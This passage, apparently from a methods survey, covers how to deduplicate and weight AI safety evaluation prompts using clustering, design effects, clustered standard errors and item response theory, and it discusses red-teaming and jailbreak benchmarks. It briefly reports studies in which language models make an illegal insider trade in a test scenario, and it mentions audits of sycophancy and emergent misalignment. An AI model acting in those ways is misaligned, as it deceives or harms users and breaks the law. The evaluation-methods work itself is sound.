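Clustering sorts a whole collection into groups at once. In *k*-means, the most common method, the user chooses the number of groups, *k*, and the program picks *k* starting points among the embeddings. It assigns each prompt to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of its prompts, and repeats these two steps until little changes. Every prompt ends up in a group, even if it resembles nothing else. Other methods, such as HDBSCAN, group prompts in dense regions and leave isolated ones ungrouped. With one of the embedding models that Damianakis and Psounis tried, HDBSCAN left 81% of the templates ungrouped.

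Prompts in a cluster usually share only a topic or style, so keeping one from each cluster would delete far too many. Clusters are more useful for saving time, because a program can look for duplicates within each one first. *Fine-T2I* searches within clusters and then across them, and keeps about 5.6 million prompts.

Clusters can also help an evaluator draw a varied sample. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) presents BenchHub, a searchable pool of 54 benchmarks, most of them about knowledge and reasoning. To limit repetition, BenchHub projects the question embeddings onto a two-dimensional map and samples evenly across it, so a dense patch of similar questions contributes only a few.

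The developers tested this by planting duplicates in a set of 7,715 mathematics questions. They picked ten questions at random and had a language model produce an identical copy of each, plus five near-copies with different wording or numbers. They then drew samples of different sizes from the enlarged pool. Samples spread across the map contained at most one duplicate on average, even when they were large, while random samples of more than 1,250 questions often contained more than five.

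The test has the advantage that the right answer is known, but it measures only one kind of error. A sampling method could score perfectly and still skip many distinct questions that lie close together. Planting pairs that look alike but ask for different things would show how often this happens. Some of the planted near-copies may already have been such pairs, since a mathematics question with new numbers has a new answer. The test also included no safety prompts. An even spread across topics is better for finding new failures than for estimating a failure rate, because it gives rare topics more weight than they have in the original collection.

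### Asking a language model

A language model can compare two prompts and judge whether they test the same thing. It can take into account a detail that barely changes an embedding, such as a "not", and its user can define what counts as the same. For example, one evaluator might count requests for a sonnet about winter and a limerick about winter as the same test, while another might count them as different tests.

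*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) uses a model in this way to check whether reworded harmful requests keep their original intent. It also checks the text itself, flagging rewordings with a similarity of 0.95 or more as nearly identical and those at 0.30 or less as possibly changed in meaning. The rewordings come from machine translation, which never refuses, whereas a language model may refuse to work with harmful text. Such refusals could also interfere with a search for duplicates.

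Comparing prompts with a model requires a call for each pair, so this method is best kept for pairs that a cheaper method has already found. It does not prevent chains either, since a model can match A with B and B with C but not A with C. Developers can avoid some of this work by preventing duplicates in the first place. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, generated exam questions from textbooks by showing the model all its earlier questions for a chapter and instructing it not to repeat them. They still ran an embedding filter afterwards.

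### Prompts on the same topic that use different methods

Ordinary embeddings mostly represent what a text is about, so two prompts that make the same request by different methods may look like duplicates, while two that use the same method for different requests look unrelated. This matters most to someone looking for new kinds of attack, who could delete a prompt that uses a new method because its request is familiar.

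Damianakis and Psounis tried to correct for this with the instruction mentioned earlier, which tells an embedding model to represent strategy and ignore topic. To see how much it helped, they removed the requests from their labelled templates, then embedded the templates with and without the instruction. They sorted each set of embeddings into 33 clusters, the number of techniques in the labels, and compared the clusters with the labels.

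Their main measure is adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for random clusters and 1 for a perfect match. The instruction raised it from 0.363 to 0.514. A second embedding model, without an instruction, scored only 0.261. No score could have reached 1, because there were 631 combinations of labels and only 33 clusters. They conclude that much of the construction can be recovered from the text alone, without training on labelled examples.

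However, the improvement depends heavily on ASB, whose five wrappers are easy to separate once a model gives less weight to the tool names. When ASB was excluded, the average scores were 0.37 with the instruction and 0.33 without it. Grouping the remaining templates by the benchmark they came from scored 0.32.

The instruction helped only within benchmarks. Two templates from the same benchmark that used the same techniques shared a cluster 47.8% of the time with the instruction and 19.5% without it. When the two templates came from different benchmarks, they almost never shared a cluster, even with the instruction. The method may therefore help an evaluator organise a single collection by technique, but it cannot yet show that two collections contain the same attacks in different words.

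### Near-copies that get different responses

All these methods compare prompts, not responses. If a model answers two near-copies differently, deleting one loses information. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) looks for harmless requests that a model accepts in one wording and refuses in another. Its collection, ParaGuard, starts from 2,000 prompts in existing benchmarks and adds close paraphrases of each. Because the paraphrases are designed to expose differences in how a model responds, the collection can show that such differences occur but not how common they are.

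Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* examines a single prompt in much more detail. In November 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn published a scenario in which a model has the opportunity to commit insider trading. Aithos, a research foundation, wrote 200 paraphrases of it. Fifty were much shorter than the original, fifty slightly shorter, fifty slightly longer and fifty much longer. It gave each version to each model 100 times and counted how often the model made the illegal trade. Three models show how much the results varied:

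| Model | Much shorter | Published prompt | Similar length | Much longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3 | about 0% | about 31% | similar to the published prompt | very low |
| LLaMA 3.3 | about 0% | over 85% | lower on average, but high and variable | lower on average, but high and variable |

LLaMA 2 failed more often as the prompts got longer, and it failed about as often on the published version as on others of similar length. Mistral, Mistral 3, Claude Haiku 3 and Qwen 2 failed most often on the published prompt and on versions of similar length.

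An evaluator who kept only one version could therefore report a failure rate for Qwen 3 of about 0% or about 31%. Chance cannot explain a gap this large, because with 100 runs the standard error of the higher figure is about 5 percentage points. But chance could easily explain a difference between two near-copies run once each. Before concluding that a model is sensitive to wording, an evaluator should run the same prompt several times to see how much the responses vary by chance.

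Aithos argues that Qwen 3 and LLaMA 3.3 were probably trained on the published prompt and developed a blind spot around it. The evidence is weak. Some older models also did worst near the published prompt, although their training data predates it, and Aithos suggests that the prompt's length and framing may simply be good at eliciting the behaviour. Much shorter versions of the scenario also leave out details, perhaps including whatever made the trade tempting. To test the explanation, researchers would have to compare versions of the same model trained with and without the prompt.

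The results are also less worrying for deduplication than they first appear, because Qwen 3's results differed most between versions of very different lengths, which a word-overlap filter would not treat as copies. The versions closest in length to the original gave similar average results. An embedding filter is riskier because it could match a long scenario with a short summary of it. LLaMA 3.3 is more of a concern, since its failure rate varied a good deal even among versions of similar length.

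Other prompts seem less sensitive to wording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) presents models with everyday dilemmas, such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. It compares 262 of these prompts with paraphrases on four models, running each paraphrase four times, and finds no statistically reliable change in how often the models put the living creature first. But this rate is an average over many prompts, so it would stay the same if rewording changed equal numbers of answers in each direction, as happened with the two bank-email prompts in the invented table.

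### When to delete copies and when to group them

Exact copies with the same scoring rule are safe to delete, because running a second copy only repeats the same item. An evaluator who wants repeated runs can plan them for every item instead of repeating only those that happen to be duplicated. The number of copies is still worth recording, because counts from a log of real use can serve as weights when estimating a failure rate.

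It is usually better to keep all near-copies and give each set a shared group number. In the invented table, deleting one of the two bank-email prompts made model B look safer than model C. If the evaluator keeps both prompts, averages their results, and counts the pair as one item out of five, both models have a failure rate of 50%. The bank email then has no more weight than any other request, and the evaluator keeps the evidence that wording matters.

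Someone who only wants to rank models can often run one prompt from each group, as long as earlier results show that the variants rank models in the same way. Someone looking for failures should keep every variant, because one that looks redundant may be the one that makes a model fail. The case for deleting variants is stronger in training, since thousands of rewordings can crowd out other examples. A developer who splits a collection into training and test sets should put each group entirely in one set, so that the test set contains no near-copies of the training prompts.

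Grouping duplicates is also easier to correct than deleting them, because an evaluator who keeps the full collection can regroup it later with a different threshold or a better embedding model. Storing the extra prompts costs very little compared with running models on them.

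## How many independent tests are a thousand similar prompts worth?

A thousand prompts made of 100 requests in ten wordings each may measure a model's failure rate no more precisely than 156 unrelated prompts would. Repetition can also bias the measured failure rate. A collection can have either problem without the other.

### Bias from uneven repetition

Suppose that 91 of a collection's 100 prompts are copies of one request, which the model always refuses. The other nine are all different, and the model complies with every one. The model is then safe on 91% of the prompts but on only one of the ten distinct requests, or 10%. Adding another 900 copies of the first request would raise the per-prompt score to 99.1% without changing the model.

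The usual error bar doesn't reflect this. If the evaluator treats the 100 prompts as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the safe share runs from about 85% to 97%, far above 10%.

This bias disappears when every request appears in the same number of wordings, since each request then has the same weight. But the score will still look too precise.

### The design effect

If each response scores 1 when it is unsafe and 0 when it is safe, the average score is the failure rate *p*. Each score then has variance $\sigma^2 = p(1-p)$, and the average of *n* independent scores has variance $\sigma^2/n$.

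Now suppose the *n* prompts come in groups of *m* wordings of the same request, and that any two scores in a group have a correlation of ρ. If ρ is 1, all the wordings of a request get the same result. If it is 0, the result for one wording says nothing about the others. The variance of a group's total score is the sum of its *m* variances plus a covariance of $\rho\sigma^2$ for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs:

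$$\text{Var(group total)} = m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

There are *n*/*m* groups. If they are independent, their variances add up, and dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the failure rate:

$$\text{Var(failure rate)} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

Survey statisticians call the part in brackets the design effect. Dividing *n* by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would give an equally precise estimate. With ten wordings per request and ρ = 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4, so 1,000 prompts are worth 1,000/6.4, or about 156 independent ones. For a measured failure rate of 10%, the 95% interval widens from 8.1–11.9% to 5.3–14.7%.

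Most of the value comes from the first few wordings of each request. With 100 requests and ρ = 0.6, the effective sample size cannot exceed 100/0.6, or about 167, however many wordings each one has.

| Wordings per request | Total prompts | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 125 |
| 5 | 500 | 147 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 156 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 166 |

Even a weak correlation can shrink the effective sample a lot if the groups are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example with 25 prompts per group and ρ = 0.1, where the effective sample is 29% of the prompts.

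Kaur takes *m* to be the average group size, which works only if the groups are of similar size. Otherwise *m* should be the group size averaged over prompts, not over groups. In the collection with 91 copies, the average over groups is 10 and the average over prompts is 83. If ρ is 0.6, using 10 gives an estimate of 16 independent prompts, which is implausible for ten requests, while using 83 gives 2.

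### Estimating the correlation and correcting the interval

The correlation ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between requests. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, estimate it for repeated runs of coding problems, and the same arithmetic works for wordings of a request. If $\hat p_i$ is the failure rate on request *i* across its *m* wordings, the variance within requests, *W*, and between requests, *B*, are

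$$W = \text{average of } \frac{m}{m-1}\,\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i), \qquad B = \text{variance of the } \hat p_i - \frac{W}{m}, \qquad \rho = \frac{B}{B+W}$$

Subtracting *W*/*m* is necessary because the $\hat p_i$ would differ somewhat by chance even if the model were equally likely to fail on every request.

Suppose a model fails on all ten wordings of each of four requests, on five wordings of each of ten requests, on two wordings of each of five requests, and on none of the other 81. That makes 100 failures in 1,000 prompts. *W* is 0.037 and *B* is 0.054, so ρ is about 0.6.

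An evaluator can also correct the interval without calculating ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. For the score $s_{ig}$ of prompt *i* in group *g* and the overall average $\bar s$, the formula is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_g \Big(\sum_i (s_{ig}-\bar s)\Big)^2}$$

The inner sum adds up the deviations of one group's scores from the overall average. If all wordings of a request get the same result, these deviations accumulate, and squaring the total makes it larger. If the results differ, the deviations partly cancel. In the example with 100 failures, the clustered standard error is 2.4 percentage points, compared with 0.95 for the ordinary one. The formula also handles groups of different sizes.

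Miller, who works at Anthropic, measured the difference on three tests of ability, using the company's models.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about shared passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H (questions about shared passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 |
| MGSM (mathematics problems in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 |

MGSM most resembles a collection of reworded requests, because each group is one problem in ten versions. Its ratio implies a ρ of about 0.28, so its 2,500 questions are worth about 700 independent ones.

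Some safety researchers now make similar corrections. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, has 8,830 responses to only 350 prompts, which were repeated across models and settings. The correlation between responses to the same prompt is only 0.171, but with about 25 responses per prompt, the design effect is 5.15 and the effective sample size is about 1,716. The published intervals are therefore about 2.3 times too narrow, although the correction doesn't change the direction of any main effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids the problem by treating a prompt, its paraphrases and all the responses to them as a single unit.

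Correcting for similarity between prompts may not change a study's conclusion. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), an image-generation safety benchmark, has 10,709 culture-specific prompts based on 1,452 underlying harms. Its main result is a gap in scores on these prompts, which is 0.82 when averaged over prompts and 0.80 (interval 0.74 to 0.86) when averaged over 1,410 groups. None of these three studies measures ρ for rewordings of a harmful request given to one model, so the 0.6 in the worked example is only illustrative.

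Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, puts the usual minimum at about 50 groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found in simulations of small tests that clustered intervals contained the true value less often than they should. It recommends a Bayesian model that includes the groups.

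All these corrections assume that the evaluator wants to generalise to other requests. If a company cares only about a fixed list of 100 forbidden requests, differences between those requests add no error. Uncertainty then comes only from the choice of wordings and from chance variation in responses.

### Repeated samples and new prompts

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and compliance the next. This adds a third source of variation. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of sensitivity to wording, separates variation between items, between wordings of an item and between runs of the same wording. For *k* requests, each with *m* wordings run *R* times, the variance of the failure rate is

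$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{k}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{request}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{mR}\right)$$

Extra runs shrink only the last term, extra wordings the last two, and extra requests all three. In the earlier example, the variance between requests is 0.054 and the other two variances add up to 0.037. Suppose a third of the 0.037 comes from chance variation between runs. Running all 1,000 prompts ten times instead of once would take 9,000 more responses and reduce the standard error from 2.40 to 2.38 percentage points. Adding 100 new requests in ten wordings each would take only 1,000 more responses and reduce it to 1.70. How many wordings to write for each request also depends on what requests and responses cost.

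Zhou and colleagues measured the limit on a real test by running 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. Unlimited reruns would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model whose results varied most. The models ran at a low temperature, which makes responses less random, and reruns would probably help more at a higher temperature.

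Miller considers a more favourable case, in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly across questions from zero to one. Running each question twice then reduces the variance by a third, and running it four times reduces it by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

Safety tests may fall somewhere in between. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench to four small models, 20 times each at various temperatures. Depending on the model, 72% to 82% of the prompts got the same verdict every time. This resembles the coding result, but most of the consistent verdicts were refusals, and models were less consistent on prompts they complied with more often. Even if a model never failed on 80% of the prompts and failed half the time on the rest, unlimited reruns would narrow the interval by a third, and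 five runs would give most of that benefit.

Larsen concludes that testing each prompt once is not reliable enough. This is fair for individual prompts, since a single response from one of the models matched the majority verdict only 92.5% of the time. Single runs are less of a problem when estimating an overall failure rate, because an unlucky failure on one prompt can offset a lucky refusal on another. Reruns are most useful on unstable prompts, which Larsen found concentrated among requests for copyrighted text. The method in Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) stops repeating an item once its estimate is precise enough. In an example with 200 items and ten planned runs of each, it removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials without changing the overall conclusions.

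Asking a judge to score the same item repeatedly also adds little independent information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that ten ratings from the most self-consistent model tested were worth 1.116 independent ratings, and twenty were worth 1.123.

Reruns are more valuable for comparing two models on the same prompts. Much of the variation between prompts then cancels out, because similar models tend to fail on the same prompts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that the remaining error in such comparisons usually came more from chance variation in responses than from the choice of questions.

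Repeated samples can also show whether a persistent user would eventually succeed. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test with 100 responses to each of 50 harmful requests. In an informal manual check, about 42% of the requests succeeded at least once. The share of all responses that were unsafe could be far lower.

Published results sometimes leave out the second figure. Kaur points to Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which describes a test with 328 prompts and five responses to each. The report says four prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal, but not how many of the 1,640 responses were worse. A reader can calculate an interval for the share of prompts that produced such a response (0.33% to 3.09%) but cannot work out how often a user would receive one.

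### When a test finds no failures

If a model passes every prompt, the estimated failure rate and its standard error are both zero, whether or not the standard error is clustered. Bowyer and colleagues point out that the usual confidence interval then shrinks to a single point, which wrongly implies certainty.

A better approach is to ask how high the true failure rate could be without making a perfect score too surprising. A model with failure rate *p* passes *n* independent prompts with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper bound at 95% confidence:

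$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 1,000 independent prompts the bound is 0.3%. For an effective sample of 156 it is about 1.9%.

The second figure is a rough approximation. Kaur warns that an effective sample size measures variance and is not a count of real trials, so it shouldn't be used in an exact formula. She recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each request its own failure probability. With 100 requests in ten wordings and ρ = 0.6, that model gives a bound of about 1.2%. This bound is lower because ten wordings are more likely to expose at least one failure than the effective sample size implies.

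Both calculations need a value for ρ, but an evaluator cannot estimate it from a test without failures. Every score is the same, so the variances within and between requests are both zero, and ρ would be zero divided by zero. The evaluator can use a value from a similar model that did fail some prompts, but the new model may behave differently. The cautious choice is to assume that ρ is 1 and count each request once, which raises the bound to 3%. A perfect score on 1,000 prompts can therefore give a bound anywhere from 0.3% to 3%, depending on the value assumed for ρ.

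The difference is just as large for AdvBench. Kaur calculates that a perfect score on its 520 prompts would give a bound of 0.57% if the prompts were independent. But Mazeika and colleagues found only 58 distinct behaviours in the collection, and counting each once gives a bound of about 5%.

### Should every request count equally?

Counting by request instead of by prompt is also a value judgement. It gives a request for a fake parking permit the same weight as a request for a bomb, and a common request the same weight as one that nobody makes. The result depends on how finely the evaluator groups prompts into requests.

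This is a good objection to treating 10% as the true score in the example with 91 copies. The repetition would be appropriate if it matched real use, as with the fake bank emails in the invented table. But counting by prompt is no more neutral than using equal weights, because whoever assembled the collection then sets the weights, often by accident. Equal weights are a reasonable default when nobody has better ones, as long as the evaluator states the choice.

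Weights based on real use would suit a forecast of how often a deployed model will fail, but the data are hard to get. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But those queries represent ordinary use, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks. Another option is to weight prompts by the severity of the potential harm, which Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) lists among the things a safety test measures. This gives an estimate of expected harm rather than a failure rate.

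If evaluators publish the result for each request, readers can apply their own weights. Clustered standard errors work with any fixed set of weights, but uneven weights reduce precision. If ten of 100 independent requests receive half the total weight, the score is about as precise as one based on 36 equally weighted requests.

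## How can the information in a single prompt be measured?

A prompt that every model refuses does not help rank them, however original it is, yet an effective sample size counts it as much as any other independent request. Item response theory (IRT) can be used to calculate how much a model's response to one prompt narrows the estimate of its position relative to other models. The result indicates a prompt's value for ranking but is a poor guide to its value for estimating a failure rate or finding new failures.

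### The two-parameter logistic model

The usual choice for safety data is the two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL. It gives the probability *P* that a language model passes an item, meaning that the judge scores its response as safe:

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The other symbols are:

- θ, the language model's ability, which is its position on the scale the benchmark measures
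- *b*, the item's difficulty, which is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing
- *a*, the item's discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point

If an item has *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, a model at θ = −1 passes 12% of the time and a model at θ = 1 passes 88% of the time. With *a* = 1, the pass rates are 27% and 73%, so a single response is weaker evidence of which model produced it.

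"Ability" here means only a tendency to do what the benchmark rewards. A model that refused everything would have very high ability on HarmBench and very low ability on a test of over-refusal.

An evaluator sees none of these quantities directly, only the response matrix. If the abilities and item parameters were known, the probability of a model's whole row of responses would be a product over the items, where $x_j$ is 1 for a pass on item *j* and 0 for a failure:

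$$L(\theta) = \prod_j P_j(\theta)^{x_j}\,(1-P_j(\theta))^{1-x_j}$$

A common fitting method, marginal maximum likelihood, averages this product over the abilities a model might have. It then searches for the values of *a* and *b* that make the observed matrix most probable. Roughly, an item's difficulty comes from the share of models that fail it, and its discrimination comes from how closely its passes and failures follow the models' results on the other items. With the item parameters fixed, the program estimates each model's ability from that model's row of the matrix.

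The scale has no natural zero, since adding 1 to every θ and every *b* leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Researchers usually fix the scale by assuming that abilities in the tested group have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Discrimination also determines how much each response counts. A pass on an item with *a* = 2 moves the ability estimate as much as passes on two items with *a* = 1, so two models with the same failure rate can have different ability estimates. An error in *a* therefore affects both the models' ranking and the item's apparent value.

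### Fisher information

An item is informative if a small change in ability would noticeably change the chance of passing. Under the 2PL, the slope of *P* at a given ability is *aP*(1 − *P*). A single response is also noisy, with variance *P*(1 − *P*). Fisher information is the squared slope divided by that variance:

$$I(\theta) = \frac{[aP(1-P)]^2}{P(1-P)} = a^2P(1-P)$$

For a model at θ = 0, four invented items give these values:

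| Discrimination *a* | Difficulty *b* | Chance of passing | Fisher information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.2% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 3 | 5% | 0.05 |

The model will almost certainly fail the third item, so the evaluator learns almost nothing from running it. It would take about 100 such items to provide as much information as the first. But for a model at θ = 3, the third item gives the full value of 1 and the first gives only 0.01, so the information in a prompt depends on which model is being tested.

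High discrimination makes an item more informative only when the model's ability is near the item's difficulty. In the last two rows, the less discriminating item is more informative because its flatter curve still has some slope at θ = 0. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) shows the general pattern on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, where information is highest for items whose difficulty is close to the model's current ability, and discrimination makes only a modest difference for items far from it.

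### Why a second item adds less, and a copy adds nothing

The information from separate items adds up. If the evaluator starts with a variance of 1 for the model's ability, the variance after several items is approximately

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j I_j(\theta)}$$

The first item with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0 cuts the variance from 1 to about 1/2. A second item with the same parameters cuts it to about 1/3, and a third to 1/4. Each item has the same Fisher information, but its marginal information shrinks because the evaluator already knows more. (These fractions assume that the model really is at θ = 0. Averaging over all the abilities it might have gives about 0.63 after one item and 0.47 after two.)

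The calculation assumes that the second item is new evidence. If it is an exact copy of the first and the model responds the same way, the evaluator learns nothing new, but the formula still gives 1/3.

| Items used | Variance from the formula | Variance if every item copies the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

Duplicates also change the ability estimate. One pass on this item raises the estimate from an average of 0 to about 0.5. If the collection contains ten copies of the item and the program counts ten passes, the estimate rises to about 1.3. A model can therefore rank higher by passing one prompt that happens to be repeated.

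### Local independence

The assumption of local independence fails here. It requires that once a model's ability is known, its response to one item gives no further information about its response to another. The fitting program relies on this assumption when it multiplies probabilities across a row.

Items can be locally independent and still have similar columns in the response matrix, since safer models tend to pass both. Ability alone might explain why the forged doctor's note and the threatening letter in the invented table had identical columns, since the same models would pass both items if they were highly discriminating and equally difficult. The 2PL handles this kind of behavioural redundancy correctly. After a model passes the first item, its estimated ability rises above the second item's difficulty, so the second item's Fisher information drops.

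The 2PL cannot handle a connection between two items that ability does not explain. *Critical Values for Yen's Q3* (Christensen, Makransky and Horton, 2017) describes one form, redundancy-dependency, in which two items are essentially the same question in slightly different words. Another form arises when groups of items measure different aspects of a broader trait. Either form can make a test look more reliable than it is.

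Language models can have this problem even though they usually answer each prompt in a fresh conversation and cannot remember the last one. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that two items can still depend on some shared factor besides ability. In a red-teaming collection, that factor could be a common template. If a developer has trained a model against the template, the model may pass every item that uses it, even if it is otherwise unsafe.

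### How duplicates distort the item parameters

Duplicates also distort the calibration. An item's discrimination reflects how well it agrees with the rest of the test, so including several copies of an item raises its estimated discrimination. Fisher information depends on the square of the discrimination *a*, so an item whose discrimination is overestimated by a factor of two can appear four times as informative as it is. An evaluator who picks the most informative items may therefore pick the duplicates first.

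Ackerman (1987), in *The Robustness of LOGIST and BILOG IRT Estimation Programs*, demonstrated the distortion with simulated students taking a 40-item mathematics test. In some versions of the simulation, the answers to the first eight items depended on one another. These results come from one of the two fitting programs, with 1,200 students:

| | No dependence | Strong dependence |
|---|---|---|
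| Average error in discrimination, eight dependent items | 0.13 | 1.25 |
| Average error in discrimination, other items | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Correlation of true and estimated discrimination, eight dependent items | 0.87 | −0.24 |
| Correlation of true and estimated discrimination, other items | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The discrimination estimates for the dependent items tended to be too high, and under strong dependence they were no longer usefully related to the true values. Larger samples did not solve the problem, and a standard test of overall fit did not detect it, since every simulated dataset passed. Ackerman warned that such items could bias ability estimates if an adaptive test later used them separately.

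In *Unpacking the impact of chronic pain*, for example, one of nine questions on a health questionnaire had a discrimination of 7.2, far above the others. It asked how much pain interfered with work around the home, and another asked the same about household chores. The researchers removed the question with the inflated value and refitted the model to the other eight.

When duplicates are a minority, they may have little effect on the other items' parameters. *Towards standardized patient reported physical function outcome reporting* found signs of dependence in 10% of item pairs across ten questionnaires. Removing the most frequently flagged items hardly changed the parameters of the others, with correlations above 0.99 between the old and new values. This fits Ackerman's results, in which the independent items were nearly unaffected, but it doesn't show that the flagged items' own parameters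 are accurate.

A collection made mostly of copies is harder to handle because the copies determine what the scale measures. If 91 of 100 prompts repeat one request, "ability" is mostly the tendency to refuse that request, and an unrelated prompt will appear to discriminate poorly even if it separates safe models from unsafe ones.

### Checking for dependence with residual correlations

The most common check is a statistic called Q3, which the psychometrician Wendy Yen introduced in 1984. For each model and item, the evaluator subtracts the predicted chance of passing from the actual response. If the 2PL gives a model an 80% chance of passing and it fails, the residual is 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. If it passes, the residual is 0.2. Q3 for a pair of items is the correlation of their residuals across all the models:

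$$Q_{3,ij} = \text{corr}(x_i - P_i,\; x_j - P_j)$$

A high Q3 value means models that do unexpectedly well on one item also do so on the other. Q3 is 1 for two exact copies with identical responses.

Many researchers treat a Q3 value above 0.2 as a sign of dependence, but Christensen and colleagues found cutoffs from 0.1 to 0.7 in published work, often without justification. Their simulations show that no single cutoff suits every dataset, because the Q3 values that arise by chance depend on the numbers of items and test-takers. The average Q3 is also slightly negative when there is no dependence, so they recommend comparing each value with the dataset's average and finding the cutoff by simulation. The evaluator generates artificial responses from the fitted parameters, which guarantees local independence, and then repeats the whole analysis on them to see how large Q3 becomes by chance.

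*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) uses this approach for scoring criteria, the separate points on which a judge grades a response. Its cutoff is the 95th percentile of the simulated values, so it would flag 5% of pairs even if nothing were wrong.

High Q3 values that arise by chance are a serious problem in safety data, because few studies test many models. For unrelated items tested on *N* models, the standard deviation of Q3 is roughly $1/\sqrt{N-3}$, or 0.12 for 77 models. About 4% of unrelated pairs would exceed 0.2. A benchmark of 1,000 items has 499,500 pairs, so the evaluator would get about 20,000 false alarms.

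This noise almost disappears with thousands of models. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) calibrated five knowledge and reasoning benchmarks on 3,467 to 4,680 models each. After adjusting for the average, they found Q3 values above 0.2 in only 0.2% to 2.1% of item pairs, and they attribute these high values to shared templates or topics. They conclude that local independence holds reasonably well.

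A collection can be very repetitive even when only a small share of its pairs are near-copies. If it contains 100 requests in ten wordings each, every prompt has nine near-copies, yet pairs with the same request make up only 4,500 of the 499,500 pairs, or 0.9%. The number of prompts with at least one dependent partner would show this repetition better than the share of pairs.

Q3 can also miss overlap. In *Psychometric evaluation of separate anxiety and depression item banks*, no residual correlation for the depression questions reached 0.25, but six questions overlapped heavily in content and had raw correlations above 0.8. This may be because a large group of similar items pulls the ability estimate towards itself, which leaves little unexplained agreement in the residuals.

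### Why deduplication should come first

Comparing the prompts' texts before calibration avoids several of these difficulties. It needs no model responses, so it works just as well with 29 models as with 4,000. Removing copies at this stage also keeps them from inflating the parameters. An evaluator who removes them after calibration has to fit the parameters again, as the pain researchers did.

After deleting exact copies, the evaluator can calibrate one prompt from each group of near-copies. If all the variants need parameters, the evaluator can adapt the method used in the depression study, which estimated the discrimination of each overlapping question in a separate run that left out the questions it correlated with, then fixed those values in the final calibration. A test built from the calibrated prompts should still use only one variant per group, or treat the group as a single piece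 of evidence, because the variants are not independent even when their parameters are correct.

Q3 can then help check whether similar prompts get the same responses, and it works better when the evaluator tests only pairs with similar text. In the collection with ten wordings per request, this reduces the number of pairs from 499,500 to 4,500 and, with 77 models, the number of false alarms from 20,000 to about 180. Prompts with very similar text but no residual correlation may be worth keeping as separate items.

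### Two calibrations of safety benchmarks

Two studies from 2026 fitted the 2PL to safety benchmarks on a large scale. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) used six benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. They took the responses for four from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, and ran the other two, the multiple-choice tests SafetyBench and WMDP, themselves. Where a judge had graded responses on several levels, they counted only the top grade as safe. The last column of the table gives the coefficient of variation of the items' discrimination (its standard deviation divided by its mean).

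| Benchmark | Models | Items | Variation in discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 0.46 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 0.61 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 0.69 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | 0.93 |
| WMDP (biology questions) | 29 | 1,273 | 0.97 |

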